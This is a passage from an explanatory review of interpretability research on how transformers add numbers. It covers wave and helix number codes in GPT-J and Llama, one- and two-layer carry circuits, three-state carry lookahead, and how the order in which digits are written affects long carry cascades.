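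A longer period makes neighboring numbers harder to tell apart. One unit is 36 degrees on the period-10 circle but only 3.6 degrees on the period-100 circle, so reading 85 from the period-100 circle alone requires an error below 1.8 degrees. The period-10 circle loosens this requirement by fixing the last digit as 5. The remaining candidates, 5, 15, 25 and so on, are 36 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so an error below 18 degrees still gives 85. For example, a reading of 290 degrees instead of the correct 306 would give 81 on its own, but gives 85 when the last digit must be 5.

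GPT-J's wrong answers are often off by exactly 10, such as 75 or 95 when the correct answer is 85. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were too low by 10 and 28% were too high by 10. A missed carry would also make the answer 10 too low, but only when the units digits sum to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were not significantly more common among these errors than among the rest. They suspect that the errors arise when the model turns the helix into an answer, because its final scores rise and fall with a period of 10, which also favours answers that are off by 10.

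Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotation in its middle layers. Attention heads bring the two operands' helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. The last token's vector in those layers fits a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the operation that combines the angles. The fit was also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which may also use other methods.

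Adding by rotation still leaves some carries. For 67 + 58, the period-100 circle gives 25, so the model needs the linear component or a wave with a longer period to get 125. Carries between three-digit tokens also remain.

### The same neurons for numbers and months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* traces wave addition to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked questions such as which month comes six months after August, the model appears to compute 6 + 8 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. It could in principle move around a circle of twelve instead, since months repeat every twelve.

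They tested this by copying part of the layer-18 activations from month questions into ordinary additions. In over 60% of cases, the model then wrote the sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. Month questions with the same answer could give different numbers. For example, March came out as 3 or 15 depending on the original sum, so at this layer the model had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

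Most of the adding in that layer's MLP depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its neurons. Each neuron's activity repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output moves the residual stream along a circle of the same period. In one test, the researchers set these 28 neurons to zero, and in another they set all the layer's other neurons to zero.

| Task | Accuracy, unchanged model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that layer's MLP |
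|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 ahead | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |

The shared neurons are strong evidence that the model reuses base-ten addition for calendar questions, and none of their periods is 7, 12 or 24. The weekday results are harder to explain, because copying between weekdays and additions works best if Monday counts as 5, and the researchers don't know why. When they steered answers by setting the circles directly, they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the answers to some questions still barely changed. Goodfire, the interpretability company where some of them work, calls the account compelling but incomplete.

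### Could a digit probe be reading waves?

Kantamneni and Tegmark remark that decimal digits are themselves a generalized helix, with periods 10, 100 and so on. The digit code and the helix code are identical for the units digit, since both put every number ending in 7, for example, at 252 degrees. They differ slightly for the tens digit. A number with tens digit t and units digit u is at 36t degrees on a tens-digit circle and at 36t + 3.6u degrees on a period-100 circle.

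| Number | On a tens-digit circle | On a period-100 circle |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 144° | 144° |
| 47 | 144° | 169.2° |
| 49 | 144° | 176.4° |
| 50 | 180° | 180° |

A trained probe can correct for this difference. The extra 3.6u degrees range from 0 to 32.4 and average 16.2, and a linear map can rotate the whole circle back by that average. Every number then lies within 16.2 degrees of the target for its tens digit, inside the 18-degree limit. Without noise, the probe would read every tens digit correctly, even though the wave does not encode that digit separately. The same holds for the hundreds digit and a wave of period 1,000, though with a much smaller margin.

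A model with waves of period 10, 100 and 1,000 could therefore pass Levy and Geva's base-ten test for numbers below 1,000 without having a digit code. It would fail the test in most other bases, which need other periods, such as 7 and 49 for base 7. This is an inference from the geometry, not an experimental result. So Levy and Geva's high base-ten scores are good evidence for some kind of base-ten code, but they can't by themselves show that the code is digit by digit.

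The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B also leave the question open. Periods of 20 and 50 could still come from a digit code, because whether the tens digit is odd or even repeats every 20 numbers, and the tens digit's remainder after division by 5 repeats every 50.

One result favours the view that GPT-J stores numbers as waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a period-100 helix to the model's early-layer vectors, leaving out the numbers that end in 3, and then checked where 3, 13 and so on up to 93 would fall. These numbers landed roughly where a smooth wave would put them, with 93 between 89 and 95. On a circle that encoded only the tens digit, all the numbers from 90 to 99 would share one point. The test shows how the vectors are arranged, but not which differences between them the later layers use.

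The digit probes' errors could provide another check. If the tens probe is reading a wave, its errors should cluster on numbers ending in 0 or 9, which are closest to the 18-degree limit. A true tens-digit circle would give no reason to expect this pattern.

An interchange intervention could distinguish a pure digit code from a wave code more directly. For 41 + 35 = 76, the intervention would replace the line and all circles with periods longer than 10 in 41's vector with those from 48's. A pure digit code should still give 76, because 41 and 48 have the same tens digit. With a wave code, the long circles would now add up to 83 while the period-10 circle still gave a final 6, so the answer should be 86, the nearest number to 83 that ends in 6. An answer of 86 would mean that the model's tens digit depends on the whole value of the operand, as addition by rotation requires.

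## How does a very small transformer add columns and carry a one?

It is hard to tell whether pretrained models encode numbers as separate digits or as a set of waves. Researchers have made more progress with small transformers trained only on addition. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) analyzed a one-layer model with three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. Each digit is one token, and the model always writes six answer digits, starting with the most significant, so its answer to 11111 + 22222 is 033333.

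Training covered fewer than two million of the ten billion possible sums, so the model could not have reached high accuracy by memorizing answers. Quirke and Barez added extra carry cascades to the training data because long cascades are rare.

### A separate calculation for each answer digit

Quirke and Barez describe the model's work as a few simple tasks, each of which looks at a single column:

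- Base Add finds the last digit of the column sum.
- Make Carry checks whether the column sum is 10 or more.
- Make Sum 9 checks whether the column sum is exactly 9.

For the tens column of 147 + 255, Base Add gives 9, Make Carry gives no and Make Sum 9 gives yes.

At each step, the three heads look at three neighbouring columns. When the model moves on to the next answer digit, every head moves one column to the right, which makes a staircase on a chart of what the heads attend to. According to Quirke and Barez, this is what the heads supply when the model writes the hundreds digit of 147 + 255:

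| Column the head reads | What it supplies | Possible values | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | Last digit of the column sum | 10 | 3 |
| Tens | Whether the sum is 10 or more, exactly 9, or less | 3 | Exactly 9 |
| Units | Whether the sum is 10 or more | 2 | Yes |

The MLP then combines the three results and turns the 3 into a 4. There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, and Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorized the right digit for each. It is large enough to do so, but they did not test whether it does.

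Removing what the model had computed before the equals sign made almost no difference. Removing the heads' output at the equals sign mostly caused errors in the first answer digit, removing it one position later mostly caused errors in the second, and so on. At every position, errors in only the corresponding digit were more than six times as common as any other pattern of errors. The model therefore works out each digit just before writing it, although it could have started on the higher columns while still reading the second number.

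To find out which head does the basic adding, Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average and tested the model on sums without carries. Replacing the output of the head that reads the current column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, roughly equivalent to the probability of the right digit dropping from 95% to 2.5%. Replacing the output of either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

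This is good evidence about the Base Add head. The evidence about the other two heads is less direct and comes mainly from which positions they attend to and how much worse the model performs without them. When Quirke and Barez trained a second model from a different random start, an automated search found the same tasks in it but could not identify the purpose of every component.

The order of learning also suggests that the model uses separate mechanisms to add digits and to carry. For the middle digits, the loss fell on sums without a carry before it fell on sums that needed one.

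### A carry that stops at the second 9

The model handles 45 + 55 = 100, where a carry from the units passes through a tens column that sums to 9. It does badly on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two such columns. The thousands digit depends on the units, but the model's attention heads reach only as far as the tens when it writes that digit. The model also doesn't store carries from one step to the next.

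In their later paper, Quirke and colleagues describe a tighter limit. By their account, the one-layer model gets 045 + 046 = 0091 right but answers 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001, because each carry moves only one column. The 2023 description implies a different wrong answer, since it lets a carry cross one 9:

| Answer digit | Column sum | Carry in, if carries move one column | Carry in, if carries can cross one 9 | Correct carry in |
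|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Units | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole answer | | 0901 | 0001 | 1001 |

The model's accuracy helps distinguish between these accounts. If carries moved only one column, the model would fail whenever a column that sums to 9 received a carry, which happens in about 17% of random five-digit sums. If carries can cross one column that sums to 9, the model fails only when a column that carries has two such columns immediately to its left. The chance of this is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%, at each of the three places where it can happen in a five-digit sum, so the model should fail 1.35% of the time.

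Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer model that reproduces the earlier results. It got 12,621 of a million sums wrong, or 1.26%, which is why the model is usually described as about 99% accurate. If the test sums were random, this error rate closely fits the 2023 description and rules out the tighter limit. The 0901 example is then probably a simplification, though on either account the model gets the first digit of 1001 wrong.

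### More heads or more layers?

More heads should help if the model fails because three heads cover only three columns. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models with different numbers of heads and tested them on 10,000 random sums. Accuracy was 89.1% with one head, 98.7% with two, 99.9% with three and 100% with four.

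Qiu and colleagues' three-head result suggests that their model can handle some cascades, even though they say that each head concentrates on three adjacent digits, which is too few for cascades. A model whose carries could cross only one 9 would score about 98.65% on five-digit sums. The three-head model scores higher, so it must often carry across two 9s. The perfect score with four heads is little evidence about longer cascades, because a carry crosses three or more 9s in only about nine of every 10,000 random five-digit sums.

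Quirke and colleagues, by contrast, found that going from three heads to four or five did not reduce their one-layer model's loss. Neither did training on more cascades or adding tokens before the answer to give the model more steps. Adding a second layer did help, and a two-layer model with three heads made no mistakes in a million sums.

One layer is enough for a transformer to add if it can write the units digit first, because it then doesn't have to look ahead for carries. Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers, and the rules allow this order. Many of the one-layer entries get every test sum right, including those with the longest carry chains. The smallest trained model on one version of the leaderboard has 62 parameters.

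*Infinity Machine* (2026) reports an even smaller entry, a one-layer model with five parameters that an AI research agent designed in eight minutes. It added all 10,010 test pairs correctly, and it can carry only because its earlier output is fed back to it as input.

### Four steps in two layers

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) examines what a second layer does. Its main models have two layers with two heads each, and add numbers of up to three digits whose total is below 1,000. Kruthoff trained six models, each from a different random start, on 30% of the 500,500 possible sums, and all six reached perfect accuracy.

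Unlike a language model, these models produce all three answer digits at once, and every position can attend to every other. Kruthoff also trained small models that generate one digit at a time and found much the same procedure in them.

The procedure has four steps:

1. In the first layer, attention brings together the two digits of each column. A head copies one digit's vector to the position of the other, and the residual stream adds the two vectors. The result still differs between 2 + 1 and 3 + 0, so later parts of the model have to learn that both make 3.
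2. The rest of the first layer sorts the columns. Kruthoff looked for the directions in which the model's internal vectors vary most. The main direction separated column sums below 10 from those of 10 or more, and after the first MLP, another separated out the 9s.
3. In the second layer, attention brings in information from the column to the right. The vectors now fall into groups according to whether a carry is due, and one head, which Kruthoff calls the decision head, matters most for this.
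4. The last MLP adds the 1 where it is due. After this step, the vectors group by answer digit, whether or not the digit includes a carry.

For 147 + 255, the first layer would mark the units sum as 10 or more and the tens sum as 9. The second layer's attention would then detect that both the tens and the hundreds receive a carry, and the last MLP would change the tens digit from 9 to 0 and the hundreds digit from 3 to 4.

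In one model, the third step also produced a wave like those in pretrained models. The vectors for the tens column lay on a pentagon, where 0 shared a corner with 5, 1 with 6, and so on. Sums that needed a carry lay on a similar pentagon rotated by one corner, as one would expect if the model had not yet added the 1.

### Removing the part that decides and the part that adds

Kruthoff tested the last two steps by setting either the decision head's output or the last MLP's output to zero. The table shows how often the hundreds and tens digits were still right, averaged over the six models. Each example stands for a class of sums with the same pattern of carries.

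| Example | Where a carry is due | Hundreds, without last MLP | Tens, without last MLP | Hundreds, without decision head | Tens, without decision head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 345 = 468 | Nowhere | 90% | 95% | 52% | 31% |
| 162 + 275 = 437 | Hundreds | 14% | 99% | 100% | 49% |
| 126 + 237 = 363 | Tens | 89% | 10% | 58% | 100% |
| 168 + 275 = 443 | Both | 14% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 147 + 255 = 402 | Both, through a 9 | 12% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

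Without the last MLP, digits that needed a carry were right at most 14% of the time, and nearly all the wrong ones were one too low. The typical answer to 147 + 255 would be 392, the result of adding each column without carrying. Digits that needed no carry were still right at least about 90% of the time. The earlier parts of the model can therefore add the columns, and the last MLP mainly adds the carry.

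Without the decision head, the model made the opposite errors. Digits that needed a carry were always right, while the others were either right or one too high. For 123 + 345, the model might answer 468, 478, 568 or 578. The results for these digits also varied widely between models.

Kruthoff concludes that the head is necessary for deciding where a carry is due. The experiment shows only that the model needs the head to avoid adding a 1 where no carry is due. The perfect scores on digits that needed a carry don't show that the model still recognized them, because a model that added 1 everywhere would get the same scores. Kruthoff also notes that in most of the models, information about the carry can reach the answer by other routes.

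Removing the whole MLP slightly damaged sums without carries, so Kruthoff looked for neurons that only do the carrying, selecting those that were more active on sums with carries than on sums without. One model had about 86 of them. When they were removed, every digit that needed a carry came out one too low, and every other digit was still right.

The 86 neurons make up about two-thirds of that MLP's 128, so they are not a small specialized group. Models with larger MLPs also used more neurons for carrying, about 282 of 512 in one case and about 650 of 1,024 in another. Kruthoff's result therefore describes what these neurons do together and doesn't show whether any one of them acts as a simple carry detector.

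Which parts of the model perform which steps also depends on its design. In three-layer models, removing any single head from the last two layers had no significant effect, probably because several heads contribute to the decision. The last MLP still did most of the carrying.

### What the second layer adds

In a one-layer model, the heads can read only the digits themselves, and a single MLP must then add the column and account for the carry. In a two-layer model, the first layer marks each column's sum as below 9, exactly 9, or 10 or more. The second layer's heads can read these marks, so the model can work out the carry before the last MLP adds it.

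Kruthoff's one-layer models, which had two heads, never reached perfect accuracy. Their internal vectors grouped columns by whether the sum was 10 or more, but not by whether the column was due to receive a carry. This need not conflict with Quirke and Barez's account, in which the MLP computes the answer digit directly from the three heads' results, without having to represent the incoming carry separately.

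The two-layer models' perfect scores on three-digit addition cannot show whether a second layer lets carries travel further. When the sum is below 1,000, a carry can cascade only from the units, through a tens column whose digits add to 9, into the hundreds. The procedure that Quirke and Barez describe would also get all of these sums right.

Kruthoff's four-digit task is harder because it includes sums such as 1447 + 2558 = 4005, where the carry from the units must pass through two columns that each add up to 9 before it reaches the thousands. Quirke and Barez's model fails on such sums, but the one two-layer model that Kruthoff analyzed in detail reached perfect accuracy. When Kruthoff removed its last MLP, every digit that needed a carry was exactly one too low. However, the model's decision head mainly passes information from one column to the next, and Kruthoff does not trace how the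 units affect the thousands when the two columns between them each add up to 9.

Models trained only on three-digit sums got just 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. When Kruthoff added 100 six-digit sums to the roughly 150,000 in the training data, accuracy on six-digit sums rose to 93% in the model studied most closely.

Carrying was less neatly organized in that model. Removing the last MLP harmed most sums but left the carries into the top three digits intact, and those carries now depended on a head in the first layer. The model's 93% accuracy also doesn't show that it can handle cascades. A carry crosses two or more consecutive columns that sum to 9 in fewer than 2% of random six-digit sums, so a model could fail on all of these and still score 93%.

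## How can a small transformer resolve a long chain of carries without error?

The one-layer model that Quirke and Barez analyzed fails when a carry has to pass through two consecutive columns that each sum to 9. Quirke, Neo and Barez later trained larger models, most of them with two or three layers, and the best of these add numbers of up to 13 digits almost without error. The July 2026 version of their paper describes the procedure they found in these models and their tests of whether the models use it.

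### A carry with three values

The procedure first gives every column a value that depends only on its own digits:

- 0 if the column sum is 8 or less, so that the column cannot carry
- 1 if the column sum is 10 or more, so that it must carry
- U, for uncertain, if the column sum is exactly 9

This value is the column's three-state carry. To turn a U into a 0 or a 1, the procedure combines it with values from further right. The combining rule is to keep the left value unless it is uncertain, and in that case to take the right one:

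| Left value | Right value 0 | Right value U | Right value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U | 0 | U | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A column's resolved carry is the carry that leaves it, found by combining its three-state carry with those of all the columns to its right. Nothing carries into the units column, so a sum of 9 there gives a carry of 0, and every resolved carry is therefore 0 or 1. Each answer digit is the last digit of the total of the column's sum and the resolved carry from the column to its right.

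Here is 555 + 448 = 1003:

| Column | Column sum | Three-state carry | Combining | Resolved carry | Carry in | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 13 | 1 | none needed | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tens | 9 | U | U with 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10, so 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | U | U with 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10, so 0 |
| Thousands | 0 | 0 | 0 with 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A model that writes the leading digit first needs the resolved carry of the hundreds to do so, and must combine U, U and 1 to get 1. If the second number were 444, the units would sum to 9 and count as 0, so U, U and 0 would combine to give 0, and the answer would be 999.

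### Combining in any order

The table works from right to left, but the rule is associative, so any grouping of the values gives the same result, which is the first value from the left that is not U. For U, U and 1, we can combine the first two to get U and then combine that with the 1, or combine the last two to get 1 and then combine the first U with that. Both give 1. The columns have to stay in order because the rule is not commutative: 1 with 0 gives 1, but 0 with 1 gives 0.

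Because the columns can be grouped in any way, a machine can work on different parts of a sum at once. With eight columns, it can combine four neighbouring pairs, then two pairs of pairs, then the two halves. That takes three rounds, compared with seven steps when the carry moves one column at a time. Electronic circuits called carry-lookahead adders use this method. Draper, Kutin and colleagues (2008) explain the classical version in *A Logarithmic-Depth Quantum Carry-Lookahead Adder* before adapting it to quantum computers. They call the three values "kill", "propagate" and "generate", and combine them using the same table as above. The only difference is that they work in binary, where a column is uncertain when exactly one of its two digits is 1. That happens in half of all columns, compared with a tenth in decimal.

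The saving grows with the length of the numbers. *BROAD* (2026), a paper on doing arithmetic inside memory chips, gives a formula for one common design, the Kogge–Stone adder. The formula gives five rounds for 32 columns, while passing the carry along column by column takes 32 steps. A transformer also has to resolve carries in few sequential steps. It handles many token positions in parallel, but its layers run one after another, so a two-layer model can't pass a carry through a dozen columns one at a time before it writes the first digit.

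### Finding the nearest column that does not sum to 9

The combining rule implies that the carry into any column comes from the nearest column to its right that does not sum to 9, which makes the problem look much easier. The carry is 1 if that column sums to 10 or more. It is 0 if that column sums to 8 or less, or if there is no such column. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) describes carries this way for sums of 32-digit numbers.

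In 265137 + 434865 = 700002, the leftmost digits sum to 6, the next four columns each sum to 9, and the units sum to 12. The four middle columns don't determine whether a carry reaches the leftmost column, so a procedure that can skip them needs only the units column to determine that the answer begins with 7.

An attention head can skip over tokens because it scores each earlier token and takes most of its information from those with the highest scores. Suppose the first layer has marked each column with its three-state carry. A head in the second layer can then find the nearest column not marked U if its scores decrease with distance and are much lower for columns marked U. In principle, one such lookup would resolve a cascade of any length.

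Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, studied the same lookup in an abstract form. A flip-flop is a one-bit memory that receives three instructions: write a value, ignore what follows, and read the last value written. When two numbers are added, a column summing to 10 or more writes a 1, a column summing to 8 or less writes a 0, and a column summing to 9 is ignored. A single attention head can read the stored value, and carrying in long additions is one use Liu and colleagues have in mind. Their earlier theory, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), covers many more step-by-step procedures that shallow transformers can carry out in parallel. One-bit memory is among the easiest of these and needs only one layer.

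However, that one layer has to come after the columns are marked. A column's sum depends on two tokens, one from each operand, so a head that sees only the raw digits has no mark showing which columns to skip. This plausibly explains why Quirke and colleagues needed a second layer, although adding one helped only with three heads in each layer, not with two.

A transformer that can represent the lookup may still not learn it perfectly. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on flip-flop sequences, and the models kept making rare, irregular errors, especially on sequences with unusually many or few instructions to ignore. An LSTM, an older kind of network, made no errors in any of 100 training runs. One explanation they offer is that a transformer's attention spreads over more tokens as a sequence gets longer, when it should focus on a single token. Training methods that sharpen attention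 reduced the errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them.

### The order of work in a five-digit model

Quirke and colleagues reconstructed the steps of one two-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. Unlike the one-layer model, which works out each digit just before writing it, this one starts on the carries while it is still reading the second number. For 55555 + 44448 = 100003, the reconstruction goes like this:

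| Token just read | What the model computes | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds digit of the second number | Three-state carry of the hundreds | U |
| Tens digit of the second number | Three-state carry of the tens | U |
| Units digit of the second number | Resolved carry of the tens | 1 |
| Equals sign | Resolved carry of the thousands | 1 |
| Equals sign | Resolved carry of the ten thousands, which is the first answer digit | 1 |

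For each later digit, the model computes the last digit of the column sum and adds the resolved carry from the right. Quirke and colleagues also wrote the procedure as an ordinary computer program, which made no mistakes in a million additions. This test confirms that the procedure is correct, but not that the model follows it.

Ablation gives some support for the second claim. When the researchers removed the head they think finds the resolved carry of the tens, accuracy fell on the top four answer digits but not on the last two. Those four are exactly the digits that can depend on a carry out of the tens.

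The location of some steps is less certain. The reconstruction places the resolved carry of the thousands in a first-layer head at the equals sign. A first-layer head reads only the tokens themselves, so it can't use what the first layer computes at earlier positions. Either this head computes the value directly from the digits, or the combining happens in the second layer.

The model also checks the tens column again just before it writes the hundreds digit, and it uses the resolved carry it found earlier only if that carry disagrees with the new check. Quirke and colleagues think this is because the model first learned to check one column, which is enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the resolved carry later.

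### Practice on rare sums

In random five-digit sums, a carry runs from the units through all four other columns only about 45 times in a million. For 13-digit numbers, a carry through every column occurs less than once in a trillion sums. A training run covers only one to four million sums, so if they were random 13-digit sums, they would almost certainly not include such a case.

Quirke and colleagues therefore altered 60% of the training examples. To produce cascades, they changed one operand's digits so that a random set of columns each summed to 9. They did something similar for subtraction, where early models had trouble with negative answers and with subtracting a number from itself. For six-digit problems, they raised the share with identical operands from 0.0001% to 0.6%.

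Training on more carry cascades helped the one-layer model learn faster, but wasn't enough to fix its errors. The extra examples expose a model to the cases it has to get right, but it still needs enough layers and heads to handle them.

Altogether they trained 46 models on problems of 5 to 15 digits. One was the one-layer model, and the others had two to four layers. Training took at most an hour each on a modest graphics processor. Counting a model as accurate if it made fewer than 10 errors per million in every operation it performs, their error counts come to this:

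| Trained on | Models | Accurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction | 7 | 2 |
| Both | 23 | 14 |

Addition is the easier task. Apart from the one-layer model, only the two largest addition models missed the accuracy threshold. A 14-digit model made 199 errors per million, and a 15-digit model made exactly 10.

These counts are weak evidence about the longest chains of carries. The one-layer model's error rate is close to what one would expect on random sums, which suggests that the test sums were random. If so, only about three in a million 13-digit sums have a carry that crosses six or more 9s, and a model could fail on all of them and still count as accurate. However, Quirke and colleagues report correct answers to individual long cascades, such as 555555555 + 444444448 = 1000000003, and the altered training data gave the models plenty of practice.

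### Do the models follow the procedure?

An automated search tested each model for components that perform the tasks the procedure requires. In all 27 accurate models that can add, it found the same basic circuit, in which some components compute the last digit of each column sum, others compute the three-state carries, and the last layer combines a digit with its resolved carry. The search relied on what the components attend to and what happens when they are removed, so it is better evidence that the components are present than that they work together as described.

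Quirke and colleagues tested a six-digit and an eight-digit addition model more closely, along with two models of the same sizes that also subtract. The outputs of the relevant heads fell into three clusters, one for each value of the three-state carry. When they used interchange interventions to swap in a carry from another sum, the answer digit that depends on that carry changed as predicted and the other digits stayed the same.

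The researchers also tested how the last layer uses the carry by moving its input gradually from the "no carry" value to the "carry" value, in addition models of five sizes and in models that do both operations. The answer digit switched abruptly at one point rather than becoming steadily less certain, as it should if the carry is a yes-or-no signal by that stage.

They also tested whether the components they had identified are enough. The five-digit addition model has 152 nodes, each of which is one attention head or one MLP layer at one of the 19 token positions. Keeping only the 48 identified nodes and knocking out the other 104 preserved 94% of the model's accuracy. Keeping a random set of 48 nodes preserved none of it. With a harsher knockout method, the identified nodes preserved only 62%, so they make up most of the circuit, but the other nodes still contribute something.

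Removing a single node usually does limited damage because other nodes perform the same function, and this redundancy increases with the number of digits. The redundancy also makes the map less reliable, since a search that removes nodes one by one can miss a group of redundant nodes.

The models differ in many other respects. For the same task, one model may use one head while another uses a different head or two heads together. Some models also compute a yes-or-no carry for each column, which the three-state carry makes unnecessary. In larger models, probes can read the resolved carry only at a later point. In models that add 10- to 13-digit numbers, the "carry" and "no carry" activations are so close together that probes can't trace where the carry comes from.

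It is still unclear how any of these models finds the column that decides the carry. The interventions show that the resolved carry reaches the last layer and changes the digit, but Quirke and colleagues did not find a head that picks out that column. Looking up the nearest column that doesn't sum to 9 is a good explanation of how two layers could be enough, but these experiments don't settle whether the models do it that way.

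### Borrowing works the same way

Subtraction uses the same combining rule with different labels. A column certainly borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, certainly doesn't if the upper digit is larger, and is uncertain if the two are equal. In 542 − 247, the units borrow because 2 is less than 7. The tens are uncertain because both digits are 4, so they copy the units and borrow as well. The hundreds digit is then 5 − 2 − 1 = 2, and the answer is 295.

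The same rule gives the sign of the answer. If the leftmost column has a resolved borrow of 1, the second number is larger and the result is negative. This is how we compare two numbers by eye, going from the left to the first place where they differ.

Models trained on both addition and subtraction use many of the same nodes for each. Quirke and colleagues built one such model by copying 48 useful nodes from an addition model into a larger network and then training it further. Afterwards, 42 of those nodes were useful for addition, 40 for subtractions with a positive answer and 29 for subtractions with a negative answer, so most were useful for more than one type of problem.

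The evidence for subtraction in these models is weaker. When only the mapped nodes were kept, the models still gave the right sign but got some of the answer digits wrong. The search had missed the redundant group of last-layer heads that deliver the borrow. Restoring about ten nodes raised subtraction accuracy to at least 0.94, whereas it took about 80 randomly chosen nodes to make much difference. The repair is convincing, but the researchers made it after seeing where the first map failed, and they tested it on only one training run for each kind of model.

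### Writing the units digit first

The model can also handle cascades by writing the answer backwards, so that 555 + 448 comes out as 3001. Each carry then becomes a local step, because the model can tell from the digit it has just written whether a carry reached that position.

Suppose the model has finished one column and moves on to the next. If the two digits in the finished column sum to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they sum to 10 or more, there is one. If they sum to 9, there is a carry only if the column also received one, in which case its answer digit is 0 instead of 9. In 555 + 448, the units sum to 13, so the model writes 3 and carries 1. The tens become 9 + 1, so it writes 0. When it reaches the hundreds, the tens digits sum to 9 and their answer digit is 0, so there must be a carry. The model never has to look more than one column back, however long the chain of carries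 is, but one wrong answer digit can cause errors in the digits after it.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* trained a model with 10.6 million parameters to add numbers of up to three digits. With 10,000 training examples, the model reached 87.18% accuracy when it wrote the leading digit first and 99.97% when it wrote the units first. In the units-first case, accuracy jumped to near-perfect at around 2,500 examples. The training sets contained equal numbers of sums with zero, one, two and three carries, because this balance had given higher accuracy than random sums.

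Models learned even faster when the training text showed the working. They needed about 2,000 examples when it gave the digit and carry for each column, and about 1,000 when it explained every step in detail. But with all of these layouts, the models failed to learn addition in general and did badly on numbers whose length was missing from the training data.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, traced much of that failure to a different problem, lining up the columns. A transformer learns where a token is from a position signal, and the usual signals count from the start of the text. The hundreds digits of the two operands and the answer therefore have different positions, and the distances between them change with the length of the numbers. They found that standard transformers struggled with long sums even when all the numbers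 were written with the units digit first.

Abacus embeddings give every digit a signal for its place within its own number, so that all the units digits share one signal, all the tens digits another, and so on. During training, the numbering of places starts from a random value between 1 and 100, so the model also trains on the signals it will need for longer numbers. Models trained on operands of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums. With these embeddings, feeding the input back in at every layer and reusing the same layers several times raised accuracy from 92.9% to 99.1% on sums longer than those in training.

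This is strong evidence about alignment but weaker evidence about cascades. Even with 100 columns, fewer than one in ten random sums has three consecutive columns that each sum to 9. Longer runs should be no harder when the model outputs the units digit first, but a test on random numbers contains too few of them to check this well.

### Which order handles cascades best?

Kim and No ran the check on long carry cascades using masked diffusion models, which begin with every digit of the answer hidden and can reveal the digits in any order. This let them change the order of work while keeping the leading digit on the left. Such a model normally fills in whichever digit it predicts with the most confidence. They compared that order with filling in the units first, using the same trained two-layer model for both.

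The table shows accuracy on 32-digit sums in which at least 28 consecutive columns each sum to 9. Random masking is the standard training method. The newer PUMA and PAPL methods give more weight to what is already easy for the model.

| Training method | Most confident digit first | Units digit first |
|---|---|---|
| Random masking | 99.2% | 100% |
| PUMA | 90.8% | 100% |
| PAPL, milder setting | 2.6% | 3.0% |

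All three models got at least 99.9% of ordinary sums right, so the usual tests would not have shown the difference between them. The models trained with random masking or PUMA solved every cascade when they worked from the units. The PAPL model failed in either order, so a good order can't make up for training that never taught the model to carry reliably.

Nearly all the errors that Kim and No examined occur in the digit just to the left of a run of 9s, which depends on a carry from the far end of the run. The models often wrote this digit too early and predicted the carry from that column's own digits. They wrote it as if a carry was coming in when the column summed to 10 or more, and as if none was when it summed to 8 or less. For a column with 5 and 1 and an incoming carry, they wrote 6 instead of 7. When the PUMA model filled in this digit before any of the 9s, it followed this pattern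 in all 751 cases and was wrong in 310 of them. LLaDA-8B, a pretrained diffusion model, had the same weakness. On 200 sums with 28-column runs, it got 8.5% wrong when it filled in digits in order of confidence, and none wrong when it started with the units.

The order in which a model writes the digits matters less on short sums. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (2025) reports that a Qwen-Math model got 99.3% of three-digit sums right when it learned to write the leading digit first, 99.8% when it learned to write the units first, and 100% when it learned to start with the digit that gives the most information about the answer. Spacing may matter too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that it does in multiplication.

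The main evidence on the other side comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that models learned to add four numbers faster with the leading digit first. In a further experiment that strengthens this evidence, they trained a model on correct answers with the units first but did not score it on the thousands digit. By the argument above, leaving that digit unscored should make no difference, yet the model stayed at chance on all three lower digits. However, adding four numbers is a harder test than adding two.

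Reversed answers also have a drawback for pretrained models, in whose training data most sums are written in the usual digit order. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* found that fine-tuning these models on reversed answers can make them less accurate.

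## Do pretrained language models compute each digit of the answer separately?

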